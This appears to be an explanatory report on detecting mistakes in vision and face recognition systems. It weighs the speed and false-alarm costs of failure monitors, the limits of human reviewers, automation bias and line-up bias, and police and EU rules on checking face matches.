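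Averaging confidence over altered copies of an image can help only slightly. It raised the AUROC from 0.920 to 0.939, which for a classifier that is right 92% of the time means 7.7 unflagged mistakes per 1,000 images instead of 9.1, averaged over all cut-offs. On a different set of 13 networks, it left the AUROC unchanged at 0.865. Using several models can also help little. Five versions of a network's last layer, which add little computation because they share the rest of the network, raised the AUROC only from 0.851 to 0.854.

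Avoiding 1.4 mistakes per 1,000 images justifies a wait of a few seconds in a hospital. In a car, the same improvement could add a couple of metres to the stopping distance when the warning is the only reason to brake.

One way to save time is to run a slow check only on doubtful images. The same study offers a rule for deciding which images can skip the six altered copies. If altering an image moves its logits by a distance d, the gap between the two highest logits can shrink by at most √2 × d. The developer measures this maximum on 1,000 unlabelled images and sets a limit that about 95% of them stay under. A new image skips the extra passes if its gap is above the limit. At most 5% of images will skip the check even though one of the six changes would have flipped their answer.

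Over 84 runs, 23% of images could skip the slow check, and the classifier was right on 98.9% of those and 82.6% of the rest. But on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs, at most 3.3% of images could skip it in any run, and at most 0.8% after the researchers added noise, blur or other damage. In fog or rain, a car might therefore have to run the check on nearly every frame, and its computer must be fast enough for that even if the average computation per image is low.

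### Watching for missed pedestrians

A pedestrian detector draws a box around each person it finds and gives each box a confidence score. When it misses someone, it draws no box, so there is no score to check. A watchlist search has the same problem when it returns an empty list for a wanted man in a good disguise.

Zimmermann, Holzbach and Lerch (2026), in *Knowledge-Guided Failure Prediction*, get around this by judging the whole picture:

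1. A widely used object detector, YOLOv8, looks for people. The monitor takes the detector's internal features at three scales, which correspond to small, medium and large objects.
2. A second network, DINO, turns the same picture into 768 numbers. DINO learned general visual features from unlabelled images.
3. The monitor condenses each network's features into 64 numbers and computes the cosine of the angle between the two lists.
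4. If the cosine is below 0.843, the monitor flags the picture as one in which YOLOv8 has probably missed somebody.

The developers trained the monitor on labelled photographs, marking a picture unsafe if YOLOv8 had missed anyone in it. Training brings the two lists closer together for safe pictures and pushes them apart for unsafe ones. Two random lists of 64 numbers are almost always nearly perpendicular, so the monitor should tend to flag a picture that neither network can interpret.

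On 2,693 test photographs, YOLOv8 alone found 64.3% of the people. When the monitor was set to flag 5% of safe photographs, YOLOv8 found 84.5% of the people in the photographs the monitor accepted. On photographs with rain, snow or fog, the share of people found rose only from 66.1% to 71.4%.

The monitor's AUROC was 92.9%. A search for similar stored examples reached 54.3%, close to guessing, because a photograph in which the detector misses somebody can look ordinary. The paper's conclusion says the monitor also achieves 85% on unfamiliar kinds of picture, but its results give 34.2%, up from 29.1% without the monitor. The 34.2% is an average that includes cartoons, sketches and tattoos, which matter less for driving than the weather pictures.

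All these tests used everyday photographs instead of road footage. Zimmermann and colleagues didn't measure the delay either. DINO has 86 million parameters and has to process every picture the monitor checks. The researchers suggest checking only some video frames. If a car's camera takes ten frames a second and the monitor checks every fifth one, a new mistake can go unchecked for up to half a second, or 6.9 metres at 50 km/h.

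False alarms are a bigger problem. Flagging 5% of safe frames at ten frames a second means a false alarm every two seconds on average, and a car can't brake for all of them.

Another approach is to compare sensors. In *Adaptive Confidence Regularization for Multimodal Failure Detection*, Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026) studied networks that combine two kinds of input, such as camera images and lidar, which measures distance by laser. They noticed that when such a network is wrong, its combined confidence is often lower than the confidence of one input alone. For example, the camera branch might be 90% sure of one answer and the lidar branch 60% sure of another, while the combined answer gets only 55%.

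Their method discourages this during training by adding a penalty:

penalty = ½ × [max(0, camera − combined) + max(0, lidar − combined)]

In the example, the penalty is ½ × (0.35 + 0.05) = 0.20. If the combined answer is wrong, the ordinary training loss stops the network from raising its combined confidence, so it has to make the overconfident branch less sure. The developers also train the network on artificial conflicts, which they create by swapping some of the two inputs' features. In use, the confidence score is the MSP of the combined answer, so the method needs only one pass.

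Liu and colleagues tested it mostly on videos of human actions. In their one driving test, a network labelled the points in camera and lidar scans of streets, and the AUROC rose from 79.97% to 84.51%. A cut-off that accepted 95% of the correct labels also accepted 52.5% of the wrong ones, compared with 55.5% for a network with ordinary training. Every point in this test gets a label with a confidence score, so the result is little evidence of what would happen with a pedestrian for whom the system produces no output.

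Zimmermann and colleagues' approach addresses missing outputs, but it would be hard to transfer to watchlists. DINO can help because a second network can still recognise a missed pedestrian as a person, but it could not distinguish a wanted man in a good disguise from an ordinary stranger unless it could recognise him. Training would also be harder. The pedestrian photographs contain 262,465 labelled people, so missed ones are easy to collect, whereas the FAÇADE volunteers supplied about 13 successful evasions.

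### Waiting for more frames

A system that films someone can wait and combine the results from several frames. Suppose a monitor flags 80% of the frames in which the vision system has missed somebody and 5% of the safe frames. If the frames are independent and the camera takes ten a second, the results are:

| Rule for raising a warning | Misses caught | False alarms per decision | Extra wait | Road used at 50 km/h |
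|---|---|---|---|---|
| One frame | 80% | 5% | None | None |
| Two of three frames | 90% | 0.7% | 0.2 seconds | 2.8 m |
| Three of five frames | 94% | 0.1% | 0.4 seconds | 5.6 m |

Using two extra frames cuts false alarms by a factor of seven and catches more of the misses, but the car travels as far while waiting for them as it does during ten passes on a single frame. The car could respond in stages, easing off the accelerator after the first flag and braking after the second.

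The frames of a real video aren't independent, so the actual gain would be smaller. Waiting helps with brief problems, such as motion blur or a turned head, but not much with those that last through every frame, such as a parked van half hiding a pedestrian or a wanted man's false beard.

At a passport gate, the effect depends on how the software combines the frames. Frontex recommends capturing at least ten frames a second and repeating the capture and comparison until there is a match or the time runs out. Each attempt gives both honest travellers and impostors another chance to match. Frontex's limit for false matches is one in 1,000. If that applied to each of ten independent attempts, an impostor's chance of a false match would rise to about 1%. Averaging the similarity scores and deciding once would avoid most of this increase.

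### When there are hours to spare

Hospitals have time to run almost any detector, but extra computing doesn't always improve the warning. *When Does Perturbation Consistency Add Information Beyond Softmax Confidence?* includes a test on retinal scans, shrunk to 28 by 28 pixels, which networks sorted into healthy eyes and three kinds of disease. Four older networks were right about 63% of the time. MSP detected their mistakes with an AUROC of 0.778, compared with 0.693 for the score that needs seven passes through the network. MSP did better on the three sets of ordinary photographs, with AUROCs from 0.883 to 0.950.

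Small changes to the images failed to reveal many of the mistakes because the wrong answers were too stable. Drusen, deposits under the retina that can be an early sign of macular degeneration, appeared in 8% of the training scans but 25% of the test scans. One network recognised only 12% of the drusen scans, and its wrong answers were as stable under small changes to the image as its other answers. Retraining the whole network, not just its last layer, raised the share of drusen scans it recognised to 33%.

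A much cheaper correction worked better. The researchers added this number to the logit of each class:

ln(share of the class in the test scans / share in the training scans)

The correction adds 1.14 to a network's score for drusen and subtracts 0.64 from its score for healthy eyes, which made up 47.2% of the training scans. If a network rated a scan three times as likely to be healthy as to show drusen, the corrected network rates it about twice as likely to show drusen as to be healthy. Across all the corrected networks, the share of drusen scans recognised rose from 14% to 53%. The correction takes four additions per scan, so it would be fast enough for a car.

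The correction requires knowing how common each disease is among the patients. The test set had equal numbers of all four classes, unlike a real clinic. In a screening clinic where nearly all eyes are healthy, the same correction would produce many false diagnoses of drusen. A hospital would have to estimate the share of each class from its own patients and update the estimates when the mix changed.

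## Who checks a flagged decision, and do they catch the mistake?

A flag passes the decision to someone else, who in face recognition is usually a person comparing two photographs of a stranger. If that person is wrong as often as the software, the flag adds a delay without reducing mistakes.

People are poor at matching photographs of strangers' faces. According to Noyes and Jenkins, they typically get 10% to 30% of comparisons wrong when the photographs come from different sources, even if the image quality is good. They make more mistakes when a face is disguised.

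### Three experiments with disguised faces

Noyes and Jenkins showed 156 pairs of FAÇADE photographs, for which 26 volunteers had disguised themselves, to three groups of 30 people. Everyone saw every pair, with no time limit, and said whether it showed one person or two.

The first group were students who did not know the volunteers and had heard nothing about disguises. They were right on 95% of the undisguised pairs and 77% of the disguised ones. Evasion lowered their accuracy by 35 percentage points and impersonation by 9.

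The second group were also students, but the experimenters told them how the volunteers had made the disguises and that half the pairs contained one. These students were right on 81% of the disguised pairs, and the difference from the first group was small enough to be due to chance. A larger experiment might find some benefit, but the warning clearly didn't eliminate the errors. A "possible disguise" flag gives a reviewer much the same warning, though about one particular pair.

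The third group, friends and colleagues of the volunteers, also knew about the disguises. They were right on 94% of the disguised pairs and saw through nearly all the impersonations. Evasion still lowered their accuracy by 11 points, to 87%.

The table compares the two groups who knew about the disguises with the 2016 network that Noyes and colleagues ran on the same photographs. The students' figures are calculated from the published averages.

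| Disguised pairs judged correctly | 2016 network | Students | Friends and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evasion | about 50% | about 67% | 87% |
| Impersonation | 100% | about 88% | about 98% |

The network and the students both did worst on evasion, but these averages do not show whether the same volunteers fooled both. The network missed about 13 of the 26 evaders. A student would correct about two thirds of those misses if the students' mistakes were unrelated to the network's, but only about one third if the students' mistakes all fell on the same 13 people.

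On impersonation, the students were a worse check than the software, and would have let through some impostors that it rejected.

A police force could use familiarity by sending a doubtful match to an officer who has dealt with the person before. This works only if the software has suggested a name. If a watchlist search returns no matches for a man in disguise, the force doesn't know which officer to ask.

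### Are professionals any better?

Noyes and Jenkins cite a 2014 study in which trained passport officers did no better than students at matching strangers' faces. Officers with up to 20 years in the job were no more accurate than new ones. Training courses in face matching also seem to bring little or no benefit.

Some people are much better than others at matching faces. Ritchie, Carragher and colleagues (2024), in *Face masks and fake masks*, tested 136 "super-recognisers", selected for very high scores on three face tests, and 175 people with typical scores. Each person judged 60 pairs of faces, and in two thirds of the pairs one face wore a mask, either real or added by software. The super-recognisers got 54 right on average and the typical group 48, so the super-recognisers made half as many mistakes. The groups overlapped, though, with the weakest super-recogniser getting 44 right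 and the best typical participant 57.

Masks made both groups less accurate. Across the two groups, accuracy was 89% on pairs with no mask, 83% with an added mask and 81% with a real one. Ritchie and colleagues also ran four face recognition networks on the photographs, and all four did worse with real masks than with added ones. Two of the networks, research systems from Imperial College London and the University of Surrey, made no mistakes on the pairs without masks, unlike either human group.

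The networks and the people made different kinds of mistakes. A mask on one face made the networks more likely to answer "different people", but it did not have this effect on the human participants. A person is therefore a reasonable second check when software fails to match someone wearing a mask.

Software may do better than a human reviewer when someone wears a wig. People who don't know a face often rely on the hairstyle, but a change of hair has almost no effect on newer face recognition systems. A reviewer who sees two different hairstyles may therefore overrule a correct match.

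Ritchie and colleagues cite a study in which forensic face examiners, who compare faces for court cases, also did better than ordinary people on masked faces, and they recommend specialists for security work. Reviewers also improve modestly on masked faces when they compare them feature by feature. A flag could encourage this by pointing to the part of the face that looks altered.

### When a second look makes things worse

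Suppose a detector flags 1,000 matches, and one in six of them is really wrong. That is about the proportion in the worked example of a detector that catches 95% of mistakes and flags 5% of correct decisions. A typical reviewer, who gets one pair in five wrong, looks at each pair and replaces the software's answer with their own:

- Of the 167 wrong matches, the reviewer corrects about 133.
- Of the 833 right matches, the reviewer overturns about 167.

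The review increases the number of mistakes from 167 to about 200. When a reviewer's answer replaces the software's, the error rate on flagged decisions becomes the reviewer's own, so the review helps only if the reviewer is wrong less often than the software on those decisions. A super-recogniser who gets one pair in ten wrong would reduce the 167 mistakes to about 100.

It would be better to treat the reviewer's opinion as one more piece of evidence. If a typical reviewer says "different people" about one of these flagged matches, the chance that the match is wrong rises from 17% to

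(1/6 × 0.8) / (1/6 × 0.8 + 5/6 × 0.2) ≈ 44%

The software is still more likely to be right than the reviewer, but a 44% chance of error is far too high for an arrest. The sensible response is to get a different kind of evidence, such as a document or a fingerprint.

Reviewer error also changes which cases are worth referring. In the earlier example of Chow's rule, the cut-off for a perfect reviewer was 98%. It falls to 88% for a super-recogniser with a 10% error rate and to 78% for a typical reviewer with a 20% error rate.

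People may make more errors than this in police work. In each mismatched pair, Ritchie and colleagues used two people who fit the same short description, such as "young woman, dark hair". But a false match in a police search is the closest lookalike the software could find in a database of millions.

### Knowing what the software decided

A reviewer who gets an alert already knows that the software has matched the faces. People tend to rely too much on a machine's output, which psychologists call automation bias. Those who trust an automated system more are less likely to notice when it fails, so a system that is seldom wrong can be harder to supervise than one that often makes mistakes.

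Ritchie and colleagues measured sensitivity, which is how well a person can tell same-person pairs from different-person pairs, and the criterion, which is how biased the person is towards one of the two answers. The typical group had an average sensitivity of 1.83. In the standard model, someone with that sensitivity and no bias wrongly accepts 18% of different-person pairs and wrongly rejects 18% of same-person pairs.

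Now suppose that seeing the word "match" makes the reviewer lean towards "same person" by half a unit on the same scale. The size of the shift is invented, but the model then gives these error rates:

| Typical reviewer | Wrong matches accepted | Right matches rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Leaning neither way | 18% | 18% |
| Leaning towards "same person" | 34% | 8% |

Average accuracy has fallen only from 82% to 79%, so an ordinary test might not reveal the problem. But the reviewer now accepts almost twice as many false matches, which are the mistakes the review is supposed to stop.

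Showing a similarity score can add to the bias. The software returned the North Carolina man who spent nearly three months in jail as an "85 percent match", according to Reason's *He Spent Over 80 Days in Jail After Florida Cops Arrested Him*. Similarity scores aren't probabilities, but an officer could easily read this one as an 85% chance that he was the suspect. In a search of millions of photographs, several innocent people may score as high.

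An agency can reduce the bias by mixing pairs that the software rejected into the queue, so that reviewers can't infer the software's verdict from a pair's presence there. Johnsen and colleagues suggest showing reviewers past mistakes that resemble the flagged case, which could give them something to check besides the detector's verdict. When their detector flagged a handwritten 9 that a network had read as a 5, they displayed the five most similar images that the network had wrongly read as a 5. They present this as a way to form hypotheses about a mistake. For faces, an officer could see earlier false alerts with similar lighting or a similar beard.

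### Why a witness is not an independent check

A witness who picks the software's candidate out of a line-up does not independently confirm the match, because the software chose him for his resemblance to the culprit, as it did in the Florida arrest.

The other faces in the line-up do not solve this. Police choose these "fillers" to resemble the candidate, not the culprit, as the ACLU points out in the lawsuit that Reason quotes. An innocent candidate is therefore likely to look more like the culprit than anyone else in the line-up. This bias comes from the choice of photographs, so it would remain even if the officer running the line-up didn't know which photograph was the suspect's.

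An example with invented numbers shows how much this weakens the evidence. Suppose a witness picks the real culprit 60% of the time when his photograph is shown. The witness might pick an innocent man 10% of the time if police suspected him for a reason unrelated to his face, such as a tip-off, but 50% of the time if software chose him because he looks like the culprit.

| How police found the suspect | Chance the witness picks him if guilty | If innocent | Chance he is guilty after a pick, starting from 50% |
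|---|---|---|---|
| Unrelated to his face | 60% | 10% | 86% |
| Face search | 60% | 50% | 55% |

In the second case, the police learn almost nothing from the witness's choice. A second witness who saw the same culprit would add little, since the same resemblance could mislead them both.

An examiner who compares the crime scene picture with the candidate's photograph has a similar problem. The examiner can reject a poor match, but their agreement with the software adds little evidence when two people look alike. Eurasia Review's *A Face Match Is Not An Arrest Warrant*, an opinion piece, proposes a useful test, which is to remove the software's suggestion from the case file and see what reliable evidence still connects the person to the crime.

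A recent Florida case shows how a correct face match can still lead to a wrongful arrest. A sex offender used two photographs from another man's Facebook page on a dating app. Police searched for the face and arrested the man in the photographs, according to Biometric Update's *With wrongful arrests, Jacksonville police show how not to use facial recognition*. The software had apparently identified the face correctly, so no misclassification detector should have flagged the match, and a super-recogniser would have confirmed it. Only evidence about who was using the dating account could have cleared him.

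Police forces generally agree that a face recognition result is only a lead. The Pinellas County Sheriff's Office, which runs the face database that Florida police use, says that results are "never 'matches'" and that officers must investigate independently. T.K. Waters, the sheriff in Jacksonville, said that if anybody offered a face recognition hit as grounds for an arrest, he would probably throw them out of his office.

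The principle is sound, but it protects people only when officers follow it. In the North Carolina man's case, the only other investigative technique Reason could identify was a photo line-up, which police showed to the witness and his brother. The man's time cards showed he had been at work in another state. The sheriff's office replied that it was wrong to assume face recognition had been the deciding factor.

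### What the rules require

Detroit has the strictest of the police rules considered here. The city agreed to them in June 2024 to settle a lawsuit by Robert Williams, whom its police had wrongly arrested after a false match. According to the ACLU's *Summary of Detroit Facial Recognition Settlement Agreement (Williams v. City of Detroit)* (2024), the aim is to end arrest warrants based on an unsupported face recognition lead.

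The settlement addresses tainted line-ups. According to the ACLU's *Civil Rights Advocates Achieve the Nation’s Strongest Police Department Policy*, Detroit police may not arrest anybody based on a face search alone, or on a search followed directly by a line-up. After a search, they may hold a line-up only if independent and reliable evidence links the person to the crime. The city also had to audit every case since 2017 in which police used face recognition to get a warrant, and a court can enforce the agreement for four years. Phil Mayor, a lawyer for the ACLU, told Fortune (2024) that police could still take a lead from the software and then "do old-fashioned police work".

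Western Australia's rules cover live cameras, where police already know whom they want and must decide whether a passer-by is that person. The Western Australian Police Force does not arrest people or use any other police power on the basis of an alert alone. A policy document from the Government of Western Australia states that live facial recognition "does not constitute identification". A trained operator and the officer who would approach the person must both confirm every alert before anyone acts on it.

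*Article 14* of the European Union's AI Act requires human oversight of high-risk systems. Suppliers must design these systems so that people can monitor them, interpret and override their output, and stop them. The people in charge must also be able to remain aware of automation bias. The second experiment with the FAÇADE photographs gives some reason to doubt that awareness is enough, although it concerned disguises and not trust in a machine.

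Article 14(5) adds a stricter rule for remote biometric identification, which includes watchlist search. Nobody may act on an identification until at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately verified and confirmed it. The rule does not apply to law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum where it is disproportionate under EU or national law. These are among the uses where a false match can do the most harm.

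If two typical reviewers lean neither way and make unrelated mistakes, about 3% of false matches would pass both. If both lean towards "same person", as in the earlier example, about 11% would. The check would also reject some correct matches, because two unbiased reviewers would both confirm only about 67% of them. Choosing better reviewers would reduce both kinds of error.

The two-person rule is not yet in force because the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed the high-risk rules for biometrics and law enforcement to 2 December 2027. Systems that public authorities already use by then have until 2 August 2030, unless their design changes significantly before that. The European Commission's *Article 26* also bars police from taking a decision with adverse legal effects based solely on a match from recorded images, but this safeguard does not start until 2 December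 2027 either.

| | Who must check a match | Must the system flag its own doubt? |
|---|---|---|
| Detroit | Detectives, who need independent evidence | No |
| Western Australia | An operator and the officer on the street | No |
| EU AI Act, Article 14(5) | Two qualified people, with possible exceptions for police and borders | No |

In Detroit, the closest thing to a stated doubt about a search comes from human examiners. The settlement requires them to tell detectives, courts and lawyers what made a search less reliable, according to ACLU of Michigan's *Facial Recognition*. A blurred picture would be one example. In Western Australia, officers consider the similarity score and technical factors before they act, but that isn't the same as being warned about a particular decision.

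An explanatory passage in the AI Act, reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, calls for mechanisms, "as appropriate", that help the person in charge decide whether, when and how to intervene. A misclassification detector would fit that description, and Johnsen and colleagues present theirs as a way to support the oversight that Article 14 requires. But In Principle's legal commentary *Human oversight of AI systems* reads "where appropriate" as a sign that lawmakers did not mean to require every supplier to provide such mechanisms.

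The record-keeping rule has the same gap. For remote identification, the system's logs must include the image that led to a match and the names of the people who verified it, according to Mishcon de Reya's *Article 12*. These minimum contents don't include a confidence score or a flag. They also include images only from searches that produced a match, so the required logs would contain no image of a wanted man the system missed.

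None of these checks would catch a successful evasion, which produces no match to confirm.

### What 1,000 flags a day cost

If each flag takes two minutes to check, 1,000 flags a day take 33 hours and 20 minutes. A reviewer who spends six hours of each shift looking at faces can handle 180, so the agency needs six people on duty. To cover seven days with staff who work five, it needs about eight, before holidays and illness. At an assumed £25 an hour, the reviewing time alone costs about £304,000 a year. If two people have to check every flag separately, the staffing and cost roughly double.

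Two minutes is generous for the comparison itself. Participants in the FAÇADE experiments spent less than eight seconds on each pair. At that speed, one person could compare 1,000 pairs in a little over two hours, but a real reviewer also has to open the case, look at other records and write down a decision.

The value of the work depends on how many flags are real mistakes. This table assumes that reviewers spot 80% of them:

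| Flags that mark a real mistake | Mistakes caught per day | Reviewing time per mistake caught |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 2 | 400 | 5 minutes |
| 1 in 6 | 133 | 15 minutes |
| 1 in 100 | 8 | 4 hours 10 minutes |
| 1 in 1,000 | 0.8 | 42 hours |

Spending four hours to prevent a wrongful arrest is reasonable, but the reviewer's attention may not last. If only one flag in 100 marks a real mistake, a reviewer who handles 180 flags a day sees about two mistakes per shift. Someone who dismissed every flag without looking would be right 99% of the time, much more often than a careful super-recogniser, and would finish sooner. A manager who judged staff by speed and overall accuracy would therefore reward reviewers for not looking.

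Expectation can also affect people who are trying hard. Noyes and Jenkins cite research showing that what people expect to see affects their accuracy in visual search, the task of finding a target among other items. A reviewer who has just seen 90 false alarms in a row expects another one. This is a good reason to prefer a detector with few false alarms, even if it catches somewhat fewer mistakes. A detector that catches 95% of mistakes is worse than one that catches 80% if its extra false alarms make reviewers miss half of the mistakes it flags.

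Agencies can measure whether reviewers are still paying attention by planting cases with known answers. Planting 50 mistakes among 1,000 flags would take reviewers another 100 minutes a day. If they caught 40 of the 50, their true detection rate would probably be between 66% and 90%. The planted cases would also make mistakes less rare, which should help reviewers stay alert. The planted mistakes need to resemble real ones and include good disguises, or the measured rate will be too high.

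Police alerts are far easier to handle. Even if two officers each spent two minutes on every alert, checking the 292 alerts in the Western Australian trial would take less than 20 hours of officer time. Reviewing the roughly 13,700 faces down to the level of one false match in a million would take a single reviewer 457 hours at two minutes each. It would also be too slow, because a passer-by would walk 168 metres in those two minutes.
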